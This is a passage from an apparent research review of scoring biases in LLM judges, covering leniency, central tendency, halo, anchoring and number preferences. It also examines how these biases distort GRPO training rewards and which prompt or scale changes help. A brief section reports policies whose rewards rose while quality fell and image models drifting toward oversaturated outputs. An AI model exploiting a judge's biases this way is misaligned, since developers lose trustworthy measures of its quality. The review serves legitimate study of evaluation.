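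It fits less well at the top of the scale, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 and to fewer of the best drawings. A judge that merely saved its top score for exceptional work would give it to the best drawings first. GPT-5 seems not to have distinguished the two levels, so lowering its threshold for a 5 would have raised the scores of both.

The researchers also tested whether the medical setting made models score cautiously. They removed all medical language from the prompt, but the share of the best drawings that GPT-5 scored as 5 fell from 22% to 5%.

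### Halo

Sunkavalli measured halo with the residuals of a many-facet Rasch model. If a judge's residuals rise and fall together across the criteria, a general impression may be influencing its scores on all of them.

In the preregistered comparison, judges appeared to have more halo than people. The average correlation between the residuals was .26 for the judges on the Brazilian essays and .15 for trained raters on the English ones. But the essays, language and criteria all differed, so Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the raters.

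The result reversed, with the median judge showing less halo than either rater. On set 7 the median judge had a halo of .19, compared with .36 and .47 for the two raters, and on set 8 it had .37, compared with .53 and .59. But the measure is unstable, as the same raters had values between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores without the judges'. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

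In a further test, six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate request, and their median halo fell from .31 to .16. This suggests that about half of the halo depended on giving all the scores in one reply.

### Scores before and after post-training

Scores can also gather around a number that isn't in the middle. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B before and after post-training. Each model rated translations for seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers averaged ten ratings per translation from each model.

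Before post-training, the distribution of scores varied between models and languages. Afterwards, scores often clustered around 8, and the post-trained models' distributions often looked much alike, even though the human distributions differed between languages.

Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis. To compute it, one takes each score's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power, averages the results and subtracts 3, so that a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. The fourth power makes rare, distant scores count heavily, so kurtosis is high when nearly all scores are the same and a few differ. If 98 translations out of 100 get an 8, one gets a 7 and one gets a 9, the kurtosis is 47.

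Excess kurtosis misses some kinds of clustering. If 25 translations get a 7, 50 get an 8 and 25 get a 9, the scores cover only three of the ten points, but their excess kurtosis is −1. If a judge gave half the translations a 2 and the other half an 8, the excess kurtosis would be −2, the lowest possible value, even though the judge used only two scores.

Post-training can cause clustering, but it didn't do so everywhere. For translations from English into German, it raised the kurtosis from 0.27 to 128 for Gemma, from 0.41 to 53 for Mistral and from 2.5 to 21 for Llama. But kurtosis rose in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, including all seven for Gemma and three of the 14 for Llama and Qwen. In a second task, rating corrections of grammatical errors, it rose in all 12 combinations.

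The English–German result may also be partly due to the translations. The human scores for that pair had the highest kurtosis of the seven pairs, which suggests that most of the translations were of similar quality. Sato and colleagues report that higher kurtosis correlated with lower agreement with people (−.60). Translations of similar quality would contribute to this correlation too, because they get similar scores and are hard to rank.

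The low kurtosis before post-training isn't necessarily a good sign, because random scoring could also produce it. Averages of ten random numbers form a bell curve with a kurtosis close to 0, and most of the untuned models had similar values. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have scored partly at random because they follow instructions poorly. Post-training improved the correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 combinations, so the judges usually became more accurate, even where their scores clustered.

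### Telling the habits apart

| Work | Judge | Scale | Where scores gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | GPT-5-mini | 1–5 | 3 |
| Clock drawings | GPT-5 | 0–5 | 1 and 4, in place of 0 and 5 |
| School essays | 18 open-weight models | 1–6 | 2 to 4 |
| Translations | Small models after post-training | 0–9 | around 8 |

Central tendency could produce the first three patterns but not the fourth, because the middle of a scale from 0 to 9 lies between 4 and 5. The translation scores look more like those of Rater 1 in the German test, who gave only 4s and 5s.

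Reversing the scale would help identify the habit. Suppose a judge that usually gives translations an 8 re-rates them on a scale where 0 is the best score and 9 the worst. If the judge is lenient, or if the translations really are good, most of its scores should move to about 1. If it favours the number 8, they should stay at 8. A judge with central tendency would give 4s and 5s on both scales.

### Why scores cluster

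Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models inherit their habits from human writing. Performance reviews and articles about business leaders tend to be positive and avoid very harsh judgements, so a model trained on them may learn to do the same. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* suggests that models may also pick up human annotators' reluctance to give extreme ratings through post-training. Neither study tested its explanation.

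If models had inherited a general leniency from their training text, they would be lenient with essays too, but all 11 of Sunkavalli's judges were harsher than the trained raters on every English set. Models might instead have learned separate habits for separate kinds of work, such as rating executives leniently and students strictly. That would still not explain why they are stricter than the people who mark students' essays, or why models that presumably learned from much of the same public text differ by 219 points. To support the idea that models inherit these habits, researchers would have to show that the ratings in the training text for each kind of work predict how models rate it.

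Another possibility is that models favour certain numbers whatever they are rating. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for random numbers from 0 to 10, and the post-trained ones strongly favoured 7. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability of every possible answer for 15 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after post-training. In all 15 pairs, post-training made the probabilities less even. The post-trained models almost never chose the lowest or the highest number. When the range was 1 to 5, the favourite was 3 in 30 of 33 tests, and when it was 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of 33.

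A judge that scored essays this way on a scale from 1 to 5 would appear to have central tendency. But three findings suggest that number preferences aren't the main cause of clustering:

- The favourites don't match. Ansari's post-trained models almost never chose a multiple of 10 between 1 and 100, whereas judges that score on such a scale like round numbers.
- In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, four of five models gave most answers a 3 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, although 4 was the most common human score. The same models seldom chose 3 when asked for a random number, so correcting for their number preferences made 3 even more likely. The correction did improve scores on other tasks, which means that number preferences probably matter in some cases.
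- When Li and colleagues replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, the overall distribution of scores stayed much the same, except for Qwen3-8B. A preference for the token "4" should have disappeared along with the token.

Post-training could also cause clustering by making a model's most likely score even more likely. Suppose that for every translation a model gives 8 a probability of 0.4 and gives 7 and 9 a probability of 0.3 each. Its scores will vary, but if post-training sharpens these probabilities, for example by raising each to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to one, the probability of 8 rises to 0.9. This explanation fits the results of both Sato and colleagues and Ansari, but it doesn't explain why 8 was the most likely score before sharpening. In Ansari's study, the favourite number between 1 and 30 differed from model to model, and the model's preferences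 before post-training didn't predict it. Sharpening also doesn't make scores cluster if the most likely score differs from one translation to the next.

Finally, a judge may give similar scores because it is unsure, which is often sensible. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median model's scores correlated at about .53 with the human scores. A rater with that accuracy would minimize squared error by spreading its scores 0.53 times as widely as the human scores, and the median model spread its scores 0.62 times as widely. By this rough calculation, the models compressed the scale no more than their accuracy justified, although there is no evidence that they adjust for it.

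An unsure judge should move its scores towards the average for that kind of work, which needn't be the middle of the scale. If most translations are good, an 8 is a reasonable guess. Uncertainty explains a narrow range of scores better than scores that are too high or too low overall. It can't account for GPT-5-mini's average of 3.57 when each level held a fifth of the items, or for judges that mark every set of essays too harshly.

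Even sensible caution is a drawback when the purpose is to find the best and worst work. Human raters gave 72 of Rangel and Davalos's 1,000 essays a 5 or a 6, and the median model gave a matching score to only 3% of those 72.

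## What anchored and compressed scores do when they serve as rewards

If a judge gives almost every essay a 3, using its scores as training rewards may do no harm or may leave the model with nothing to learn from, depending on what the training algorithm does with them.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight. The judge scores each one, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

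**advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets the advantages to zero. Either way, the policy learns nothing from that group's rewards.

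### Distortions that cancel

Suppose a judge scores every answer in a group as offset + slope × quality, without rounding. The offset is in every reward and in the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. The slope multiplies both the true differences between answers and their standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. A judge that takes two points off every score and uses only a third of the scale therefore produces the same advantages as a perfect one.

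Anchoring cancels in the same way if every answer in the group has the same anchor, because a shared anchor only lowers the slope and changes the offset.

Rounding changes this. For example, suppose a judge scores four answers with true qualities of 4, 6, 7 and 9, and reports 7 + b × (quality − 7) for each, where b is the slope.

| b | Before rounding | After rounding | Advantages after rounding |
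|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 6.1, 6.7, 7.0, 7.6 | 6, 7, 7, 8 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.15 | 6.55, 6.85, 7.0, 7.3 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With b at 0.3, the policy can no longer learn that the third answer is better than the second, and with b at 0.15 it learns nothing. Without rounding, all three judges would produce the advantages in the first row, which is one reason to use the mean of the judge's score distribution instead of a whole-number score.

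Rounding also stops the offset from cancelling out. If the judge in the last row were 0.4 points more lenient, the rounded scores would be 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the best answer would get an advantage of 1.73. The ends of the scale have a similar effect. On a scale that stops at 10, a judge with a slope of 1 that added four points to every score would have to give each of the three best answers a 10.

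### When small differences become large

Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of compressed differences, but it also enlarges the noise. Suppose the judge's unrounded scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. For the four answers above, noise would account for about 3% of the expected variance in rewards with a slope of 1, and for 55% with a slope of 0.15. The advantages would be about equally large, so the policy would change just as much with a slope of 0.15, even though the differences would be mostly random. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point that a judge's errors matter when they are large compared with the real differences within a group.

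In the extreme case, four equally good answers score 6.99, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01. They get the same advantages as answers that score 6, 7, 7 and 8, apart from the effect of any small constant in the denominator.

Rewards of 0 or 1 largely avoid this problem. In a group of eight with at least one of each, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares this with a reward equal to the share of people who named a recommended item. With 40 people, an item named by one person can earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. One training run with such rewards went badly wrong after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on answer length, trained normally. The study therefore treats this 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

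Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification for a failure in training image generators. The reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and during training the scores rose while the pictures became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. However, a reward model that prefers dark pictures would push the policy towards them even without the division. The researchers note that shrinking the advantages would weaken this push but not remove it.

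Some developers leave out the division, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does when it combines a judge's overall score with rubric and code checks. The offset still cancels, but the slope doesn't, so a judge with a slope of 0.15 changes the policy only 0.15 times as much as a judge with a slope of 1. But large differences in reward then count for more than small ones. In an example from *GDPO* (2026), rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2 with the division, and advantages half as large without it. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that when rewards can take more than two values, the division can change the average direction in which training moves the policy.

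### Distortions that remain

GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if the judge is harsher on one prompt than on another. This difference does affect algorithms that subtract the mean score of a whole batch. Suppose three answers to one prompt get 4, 5 and 6, and an equally good set of answers to another prompt gets 7, 8 and 9. The batch mean is 6.5, so even the best answer to the first prompt gets a negative advantage. Over many samples this effect averages out, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one and so cannot all fall. With only a few answers per prompt, it adds noise.

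**Thresholds.** Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge scores it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. With an accurate judge, answers that deserve 4, 6, 7 and 9 earn 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the judge scores every answer one point too low, only the best one passes. If it scores them three points too low, all four fail and the policy learns nothing from them.

A constant offset in the judge's scores still cancels when those scores are added to other rewards, provided the judge scores every answer. If answers that fail a format check get a flat 0 instead of a score, the judge's leniency becomes a bonus for passing the check.

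The slope doesn't cancel when rewards are added, because it determines how much the judge's score counts. Suppose correct formatting earns two extra points. An answer of quality 9 with bad formatting beats an answer of quality 6 with good formatting by 9 to 8. If the judge compresses its scores with a slope b of 0.3, the weaker answer wins by 8.7 to 7.6. Putting all the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, as Weng and colleagues do, doesn't fully solve this, because a judge that gives only 7s and 8s out of 10 can change the total by only 0.1. If the judge gives every answer the same score, only the other reward guides training, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows for a reward based on running the model's solution.

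*GDPO* deals with unequal scales by normalising each reward separately before adding them. This restores a compressed judge's influence, but it gives the same influence to a judge whose scores differ only by chance.

Anchoring doesn't cancel out when answers in the same group have different earlier scores. Suppose four answers deserve 6, 7, 7 and 8, and one of the 7s is a revision whose earlier score of 1 is still in the judge's prompt. If the judge moves its score a third of the way towards that 1, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did on one summary, it gives the revision a 5.

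| Answer | Advantage without the anchor | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves 6 | −1.41 | −0.45 |
| Deserves 7, anchored on a 1 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Deserves 7 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Deserves 8 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Training would now discourage the revision more than the worst answer. The other answers' advantages have also moved closer together. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses the general case, in which a single reward far from the rest erases the contrast among the others.

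This could happen when a policy revises its work over several rounds and each answer has its own history. If all the answers in a group are revisions of the same draft, they share an earlier score, and a constant pull toward that score cancels out. These are predictions from the formula, because the experiments on prior scores measured the judges' scores but didn't use them to train a policy.

### Ties in training experiments

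*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measured how often ties occur in real training. Two small Qwen models learned to answer medical and scientific questions. They produced eight answers per question, and a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. When the judge gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers to the same question had equal rewards. In 3% to 8% of the groups of eight answers, all the rewards were equal.

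Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The trained policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge and three of the eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. The largest gain was 0.032 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Ties became more common when the judge assessed all the criteria in one reply. In that setup, Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met, including more that weren't. In the worst case, the share of tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%, and the share of groups with eight equal rewards rose from 3% to 34%. The policy's score on the matching science test fell only from 0.516 to 0.494.

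Another comparison from the same study suggests that ties can be almost harmless. When gpt-oss-20b judged medical answers without explaining its verdicts, 69% of pairs tied, compared with 35% when it wrote an explanation first. Yet the policies trained with these two kinds of verdict scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321). The tie counts cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not describe all of training. The remaining groups may also have been informative enough for training.

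Two other studies replaced hard verdicts with the judge's probabilities. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The trained model scored 46.73 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading rubrics, when the judge gave pass-or-fail verdicts, and 49.83 when it gave the probability of a pass. The researchers attribute the difference to ties. But on another medical benchmark, the two versions differed by only 0.07 points.

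Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, report a larger gain with a pair of judges, from 0.295 to 0.364 on HealthBench. But the gain can't be credited to finer scores alone, because the two versions differed in several ways. The first averaged whole-number ratings from a ten-point scale. The second, a probability-based reward, used the mean of each judge's distribution on a five-point scale and gave more weight to the more confident judge. Both ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. Without that filter, the probability-based reward scored 0.330, slightly below either judge alone.

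A more capable judge can still produce many ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges assessed descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing. The stronger judge was better at ranking them but worse at scoring them, because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs it scored were tied. When it ranked the descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

### Biases that vary within a group

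Liu and colleagues also trained the same model with five different judges and the same rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339. A constant difference in severity cannot explain this spread, because it cancels unless scores reach the end of the scale. The judges must have differed in how they ranked answers, how often they gave tied scores or how noisy their scores were. But the confidence intervals come from resampling the test questions rather than repeating the training, so part of the spread could be chance.

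The clearest difference was in answer length. Before training, about 4% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, 97% did with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and 16% did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A preference for long answers doesn't cancel out within a group, because it raises some rewards more than others. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share of answers reaching the limit from 43% to 0.2%, and the score on a subset of HealthBench rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

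### As training goes on

Even a judge that separates answers well at first may stop doing so as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026) tracked criteria for video scripts and found that all eight answers got full credit on more and more of them. To test the effect of new criteria, the researchers split training from one checkpoint into two branches, one with the old rubric and the other with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts for all three types of video. This is good evidence that updating the rubric helps, although the update also changes what the policy learns to do.

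In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) used a relative of the Rasch model to estimate each answer's quality from the pattern of criteria it was judged to meet. A policy trained with this estimate as its reward scored 1.7 points higher on average than one trained on summed points.

Rewards can also keep rising while quality falls. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this in policies trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring. Their rewards went up, but a stronger judge began to score their answers lower. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with both their training judges and the stronger judge.

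In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research reports and tested it after one and two passes through the data. The untrained model scored 32.13.

| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One overall score, with Dr. GRPO | 35.95 | 37.38 |
| Rubric scores, added together | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Rubric scores, normalised separately | 40.61 | 50.71 |
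| Share of side-by-side comparisons won | 46.25 | 50.57 |

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did worse than ordinary GRPO after one pass and better after two, so these results don't settle whether the division helps. With a single overall score, the second pass erased everything the model had gained in the first. Normalising the rubric scores separately eventually worked as well as comparing answers side by side, which suggests that unequal spreads were part of the problem with adding the scores.

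The best tournament, in which answers competed over several rounds, reached 55.09. But each result comes from a single training run, and after one pass the ten tournament designs ranged from 41.17 to 52.28 with no clear pattern. The same judge model supplied the rewards and graded the final reports, so some of the gains may reflect its preferences.

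## Changing how the score is given: instructions, examples, scales and side-by-side rating

Developers can try to prevent some of these distortions when the judge gives its score. Organisations do this with human raters by training them, redesigning the scale or having them compare several people at once. Each technique has a rough counterpart in a prompt, but the prompt version of training leaves out much of what seems to help people.

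### Training raters

In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt sorted rater training into four types and combined the results of earlier experiments. Rater error training explains errors such as leniency, central tendency and halo, shows how they appear in a set of scores, and warns raters to avoid them. Performance dimension training teaches raters what each criterion means, and behavioural observation training teaches them to watch closely and take notes.

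The fourth type, frame-of-reference training, is meant to give all raters the same standard. *Teaching raters to see* describes a version in which raters compare examples of different performance levels, score practice examples, get feedback on their scores and discuss the reasoning behind them. The feedback usually shows how experts scored the same examples.

Frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate, meaning their scores come closer to the experts'. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) gives the average improvement as 0.83 standard deviations in Woehr and Huffcutt's review and 0.50 in a later review, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). The later review covered more than four times as many studies, so 0.50 is probably the better estimate. If accuracy is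 normally distributed, about 69% of trained raters would then be more accurate than the average untrained rater.

Roch and colleagues also found that the training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. It seems to help most with differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores. A rater's severity doesn't affect this correlation, so trained raters must be getting better at telling performances apart, whether or not they also use the scale better.

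Training that warns raters about errors has worked less well. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, then had them rate people on video. The accuracy training, which Rosales Sánchez and colleagues class as performance dimension training, increased accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo without making ratings more accurate.

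A rater can reduce halo by learning to give more varied scores, without becoming more accurate. Suppose a student deserves a 4 for organisation and a 4 for vocabulary. A rater who has heard that similar scores are suspicious might change the vocabulary score to a 2. The rater then appears to have less halo, but the vocabulary score is wrong. Similarly, a rater who has heard about leniency may mark everybody down, including people whose scores were already right.

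A remedy may reduce the rating error it targets without making ratings more accurate, so a drop in that error is not enough to show that the remedy works. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only .05 between measures of rater error (halo, leniency and restriction of range) and measures of accuracy.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared several training programmes, first with 85 students and then with 42 employees. People given error training knew more about rating biases, but the group whose programme combined all four types of training gave the ratings of task performance closest to the experts'. Each student group had only 15 to 19 members, who joined according to when they were free, so these differences may not be due to the training alone.

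### Warnings and criteria in a prompt

Warning a model can also change an error without removing it. For example, the warning to disregard earlier scores stopped GPT-4.1 from following them, but its own scores were still too low.

Warning a model about position bias can make the bias worse. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project reports that eight models, choosing repeatedly between two answers, picked the second about 61% of the time. When the answers were labelled (A) and (B), an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second answer by more than five percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. Models may correct in the wrong direction because the instruction doesn't specify which position they favour.

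Telling a judge what to look for works better on average, as it did for Pulakos's raters. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each question has four answers, one better than the rest. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and got the question right only if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

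Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt for each category of question. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. These sentences raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. When the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer, the added sentences raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%.

The effect differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. With eight scores per answer, the sentence about mathematics raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 183 mathematics questions from 74.9% to 79.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. Sonnet's overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 82.7% to 83.4%, because it improved on other categories, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the drop in mathematics.

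### Benchmark examples in a prompt

Lail and Markham also tested the closest equivalent, in a prompt, to the examples used in frame-of-reference training. Before each answer was scored, they showed GPT-5.4 a different question, an answer to it and that answer's score out of 10. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 then picked out the best of the four answers.

| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
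|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

When the judge scored each answer once, every kind of example helped a little, and a bad answer helped most. These gains were small compared with the 95% margin of error, about two points for each figure, and they disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores. An off-topic example helped as much as a good answer from the right category, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from showing the judge what a good answer to that kind of question looks like. Lail and Markham think the examples gave the judge a general sense of the scale. But they didn't test an example without its score, so the extra text alone might have had the same effect.

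We can't learn much from these results about using benchmark examples the way examiners do. GPT-5.4 scored the example, so the score couldn't show the judge where people would draw the line between a 6 and a 7. The test also measured only whether the best answer ranked first. If an example had corrected a judge that was two points too harsh on everything, the order of the answers would have stayed the same and the test would have shown no improvement.

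The prompt also left out practice and feedback, which may be what makes the training work. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the components of frame-of-reference training, found that making practice ratings improved accuracy. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, concluded that a written list of benchmarks wasn't enough for at least some raters. It suggests that these raters would benefit from discussing the levels and seeing examples of how they differ.

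A model judge can't carry what it learns from practice to the next essay, as a trained examiner does, because it starts each call with the same weights and has to be shown the examples again. A developer could put practice scores and corrections in the prompt, but these would add more numbers for the judge to anchor on. Fine-tuning the judge on expert-scored work would be closer to lasting learning, though it is a much bigger change than editing a prompt.

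A judge that anchors on a benchmark example can look successfully calibrated. Suppose three essays deserve 3, 6 and 9, and a judge that is two points too severe gives them 1, 4 and 7. If the prompt then includes an example that experts marked 6, the judge might correct its severity, or it might only move each score a third of the way towards 6.

| | Weak essay | Average essay | Strong essay |
|---|---|---|---|
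| Deserved score | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Severe judge, no example | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Judge that learns the standard | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Judge that anchors on the 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Anchoring halves the average error, from two points to one, even though the judge has learned nothing about the standard. It also compresses the scores from a six-point range to a four-point range. A developer who measured only average error would conclude that the example had worked, but checking the slope as well would reveal the compression. Examples from both ends of the scale might reduce the pull towards any one number, but Lail and Markham's test of this arrangement measured only which answer came first.

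### Rating several people or answers together

Rating several employees together makes the differences between them easier to see than rating one at a time, when the rater has to remember what "good" means. Rilke and Sliwka cite psychological studies in which such comparisons led people to give more varied and more accurate ratings.

Some companies also prescribe a distribution of ratings, such as 20% of staff at each level. If managers comply, this removes leniency and central tendency from the overall distribution, but it doesn't ensure that the right people get the low ratings. In a small team, it may also force a manager to give a low rating when nobody deserves one.

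Rilke and Sliwka tried both techniques on GPT-5-mini. They put the chief executives and the job applications into random groups of three or five, and the model rated everyone in a group in one reply. The rating scale had either the ordinary labels or levels defined as fifths of everyone being rated, not just those in the group.

When GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives in groups, its scores were more spread out, but it still rarely gave the lowest one. Even in groups of five, with the levels defined as fifths, it put only 0.8% of the executives in the bottom fifth, compared with 0.2% when it rated them one at a time. The average score rose from 3.57 to 3.68, further from the target of 3, as the model's use of high scores increased more than its use of low ones.

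The results were much better for the job applications. When GPT-5-mini scored them in groups of five, with the levels defined as fifths, it gave each score to roughly 20% of the applications. The average score also fell by about half a point.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever bias is stronger, central tendency for the executives and leniency for the applications. This explanation doesn't fit the executives very well, because their ratings were already too lenient when the levels were fifths, and comparison made them even more lenient. A simpler possibility is that the model had something to compare only for the applications. The prompts contained the full text of each application, but only the names of the executives and their companies.

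The applications also show that a better distribution isn't the same as better ratings. Rilke and Sliwka measured the average distance between each rating and the application's intended quality level.

| Scale | Rated alone | In groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Fifths | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Comparison made the ratings more accurate with either scale. Prescribing the distribution brought it much closer to the target but made little difference to accuracy.

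A rater could even match the target exactly by giving each score once in every group of five. But only about 4% of random groups (5!/5⁵) contain one application from each fifth, so a rater who ranked every group perfectly and scored this way would still be wrong by 0.59 points on average. GPT-5-mini's error was slightly smaller, at 0.53, so it wasn't just giving each score once per group.

GRPO training already groups the answers to each prompt, so a judge could score them together. This would help it notice small differences, but it brings back the risk that one answer's score affects the next. The order of the answers may matter too, as it did in Padolsey's comparisons. Developers can check for this by presenting the same answers in different orders.

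With only two answers, the judge can choose the better one instead of scoring each. The judge's severity then has no effect, but the choice doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

### The length and range of the scale

*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* summarises many comparisons of rating formats and concludes that changing the scale hasn't been a particularly useful way to improve performance ratings by human raters. Borman found that the format affected accuracy, but no format was consistently the best for both jobs he studied.

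The scale seems to matter for models. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared each item's average human score with its average model score, using a measure of agreement that is 1 when the scores match exactly. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

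The scales had different ranges of numbers, but everyone could give fractions. A judge on the scale from 0 to 5 could answer 3.7, which is as fine a distinction as 74 out of 100, so the result isn't evidence that judges need fewer levels to choose from.

The advantage of 0–5 is also small and doesn't hold everywhere. The average gap between the human and model scores was 11.1% of the scale on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10. Agreement was highest with 0–100 on sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905 with 0–5) and with 0–10 on open-ended answers (0.570, against 0.517 with 0–5). Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

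The human raters changed scales too, which makes the cause harder to identify. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The men's agreement with the models also fell more than the women's. So part of the problem with 0–10 may come from how some of the human raters used it. A researcher could isolate the effect on the models by keeping one set of human scores as the reference and changing only the models' scale.

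Sato and colleagues kept the human scores fixed when they changed the range for their four small models. On corrections of English grammar, a scale from 1 to 5 produced less clustering than one from 0 to 9 for all four models, though the difference was tiny for Qwen. Correlation with the human scores rose for three models, including Mistral (from .25 to .33) and Llama (from .18 to .25), but fell for Qwen (from .37 to .35).

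The results for English-to-German translations were less consistent. The 1–5 scale reduced clustering for three models and increased it for Qwen. Gemma did better with 1–100 than with 0–9, but its correlation with the human scores only rose from .08 to .14, still too low to be useful. Llama and Qwen did slightly worse with 1–100. Sato and colleagues recommend choosing the range separately for each model and task, using work with known scores.

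The best scale also depends on what the scores are for. Scores on a short whole-number scale may agree well with people's ratings but produce more ties when used as rewards. Allowing decimals eases this trade-off.

### Letters and words instead of numbers

Replacing numbers with letters can change scores a lot. When Padolsey asked models how much sexism a text contained, the average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant the most sexism. Padolsey suggests that models have learned from things like star ratings that higher numbers are better, and so avoid giving a high number to something bad.

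The letters could have caused a similar problem, because an A is usually a good grade and a model might therefore give one to a harmless text. The order of the levels may also have changed, since A to E runs from most to least sexism and 1 to 5 from least to most. One can't tell which score was more accurate without knowing how sexist the text was. Earlier tests of letter grades for ordinary answer quality found much smaller changes in most judges, so the large gap may be specific to scales on which a high score is bad.

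A more radical change is to have the model answer in words and then use a separate method to convert the answer to a number. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* does this with embeddings, comparing the answer's meaning with that of each scale label. The study tested this method on survey answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in the role of imaginary respondents.

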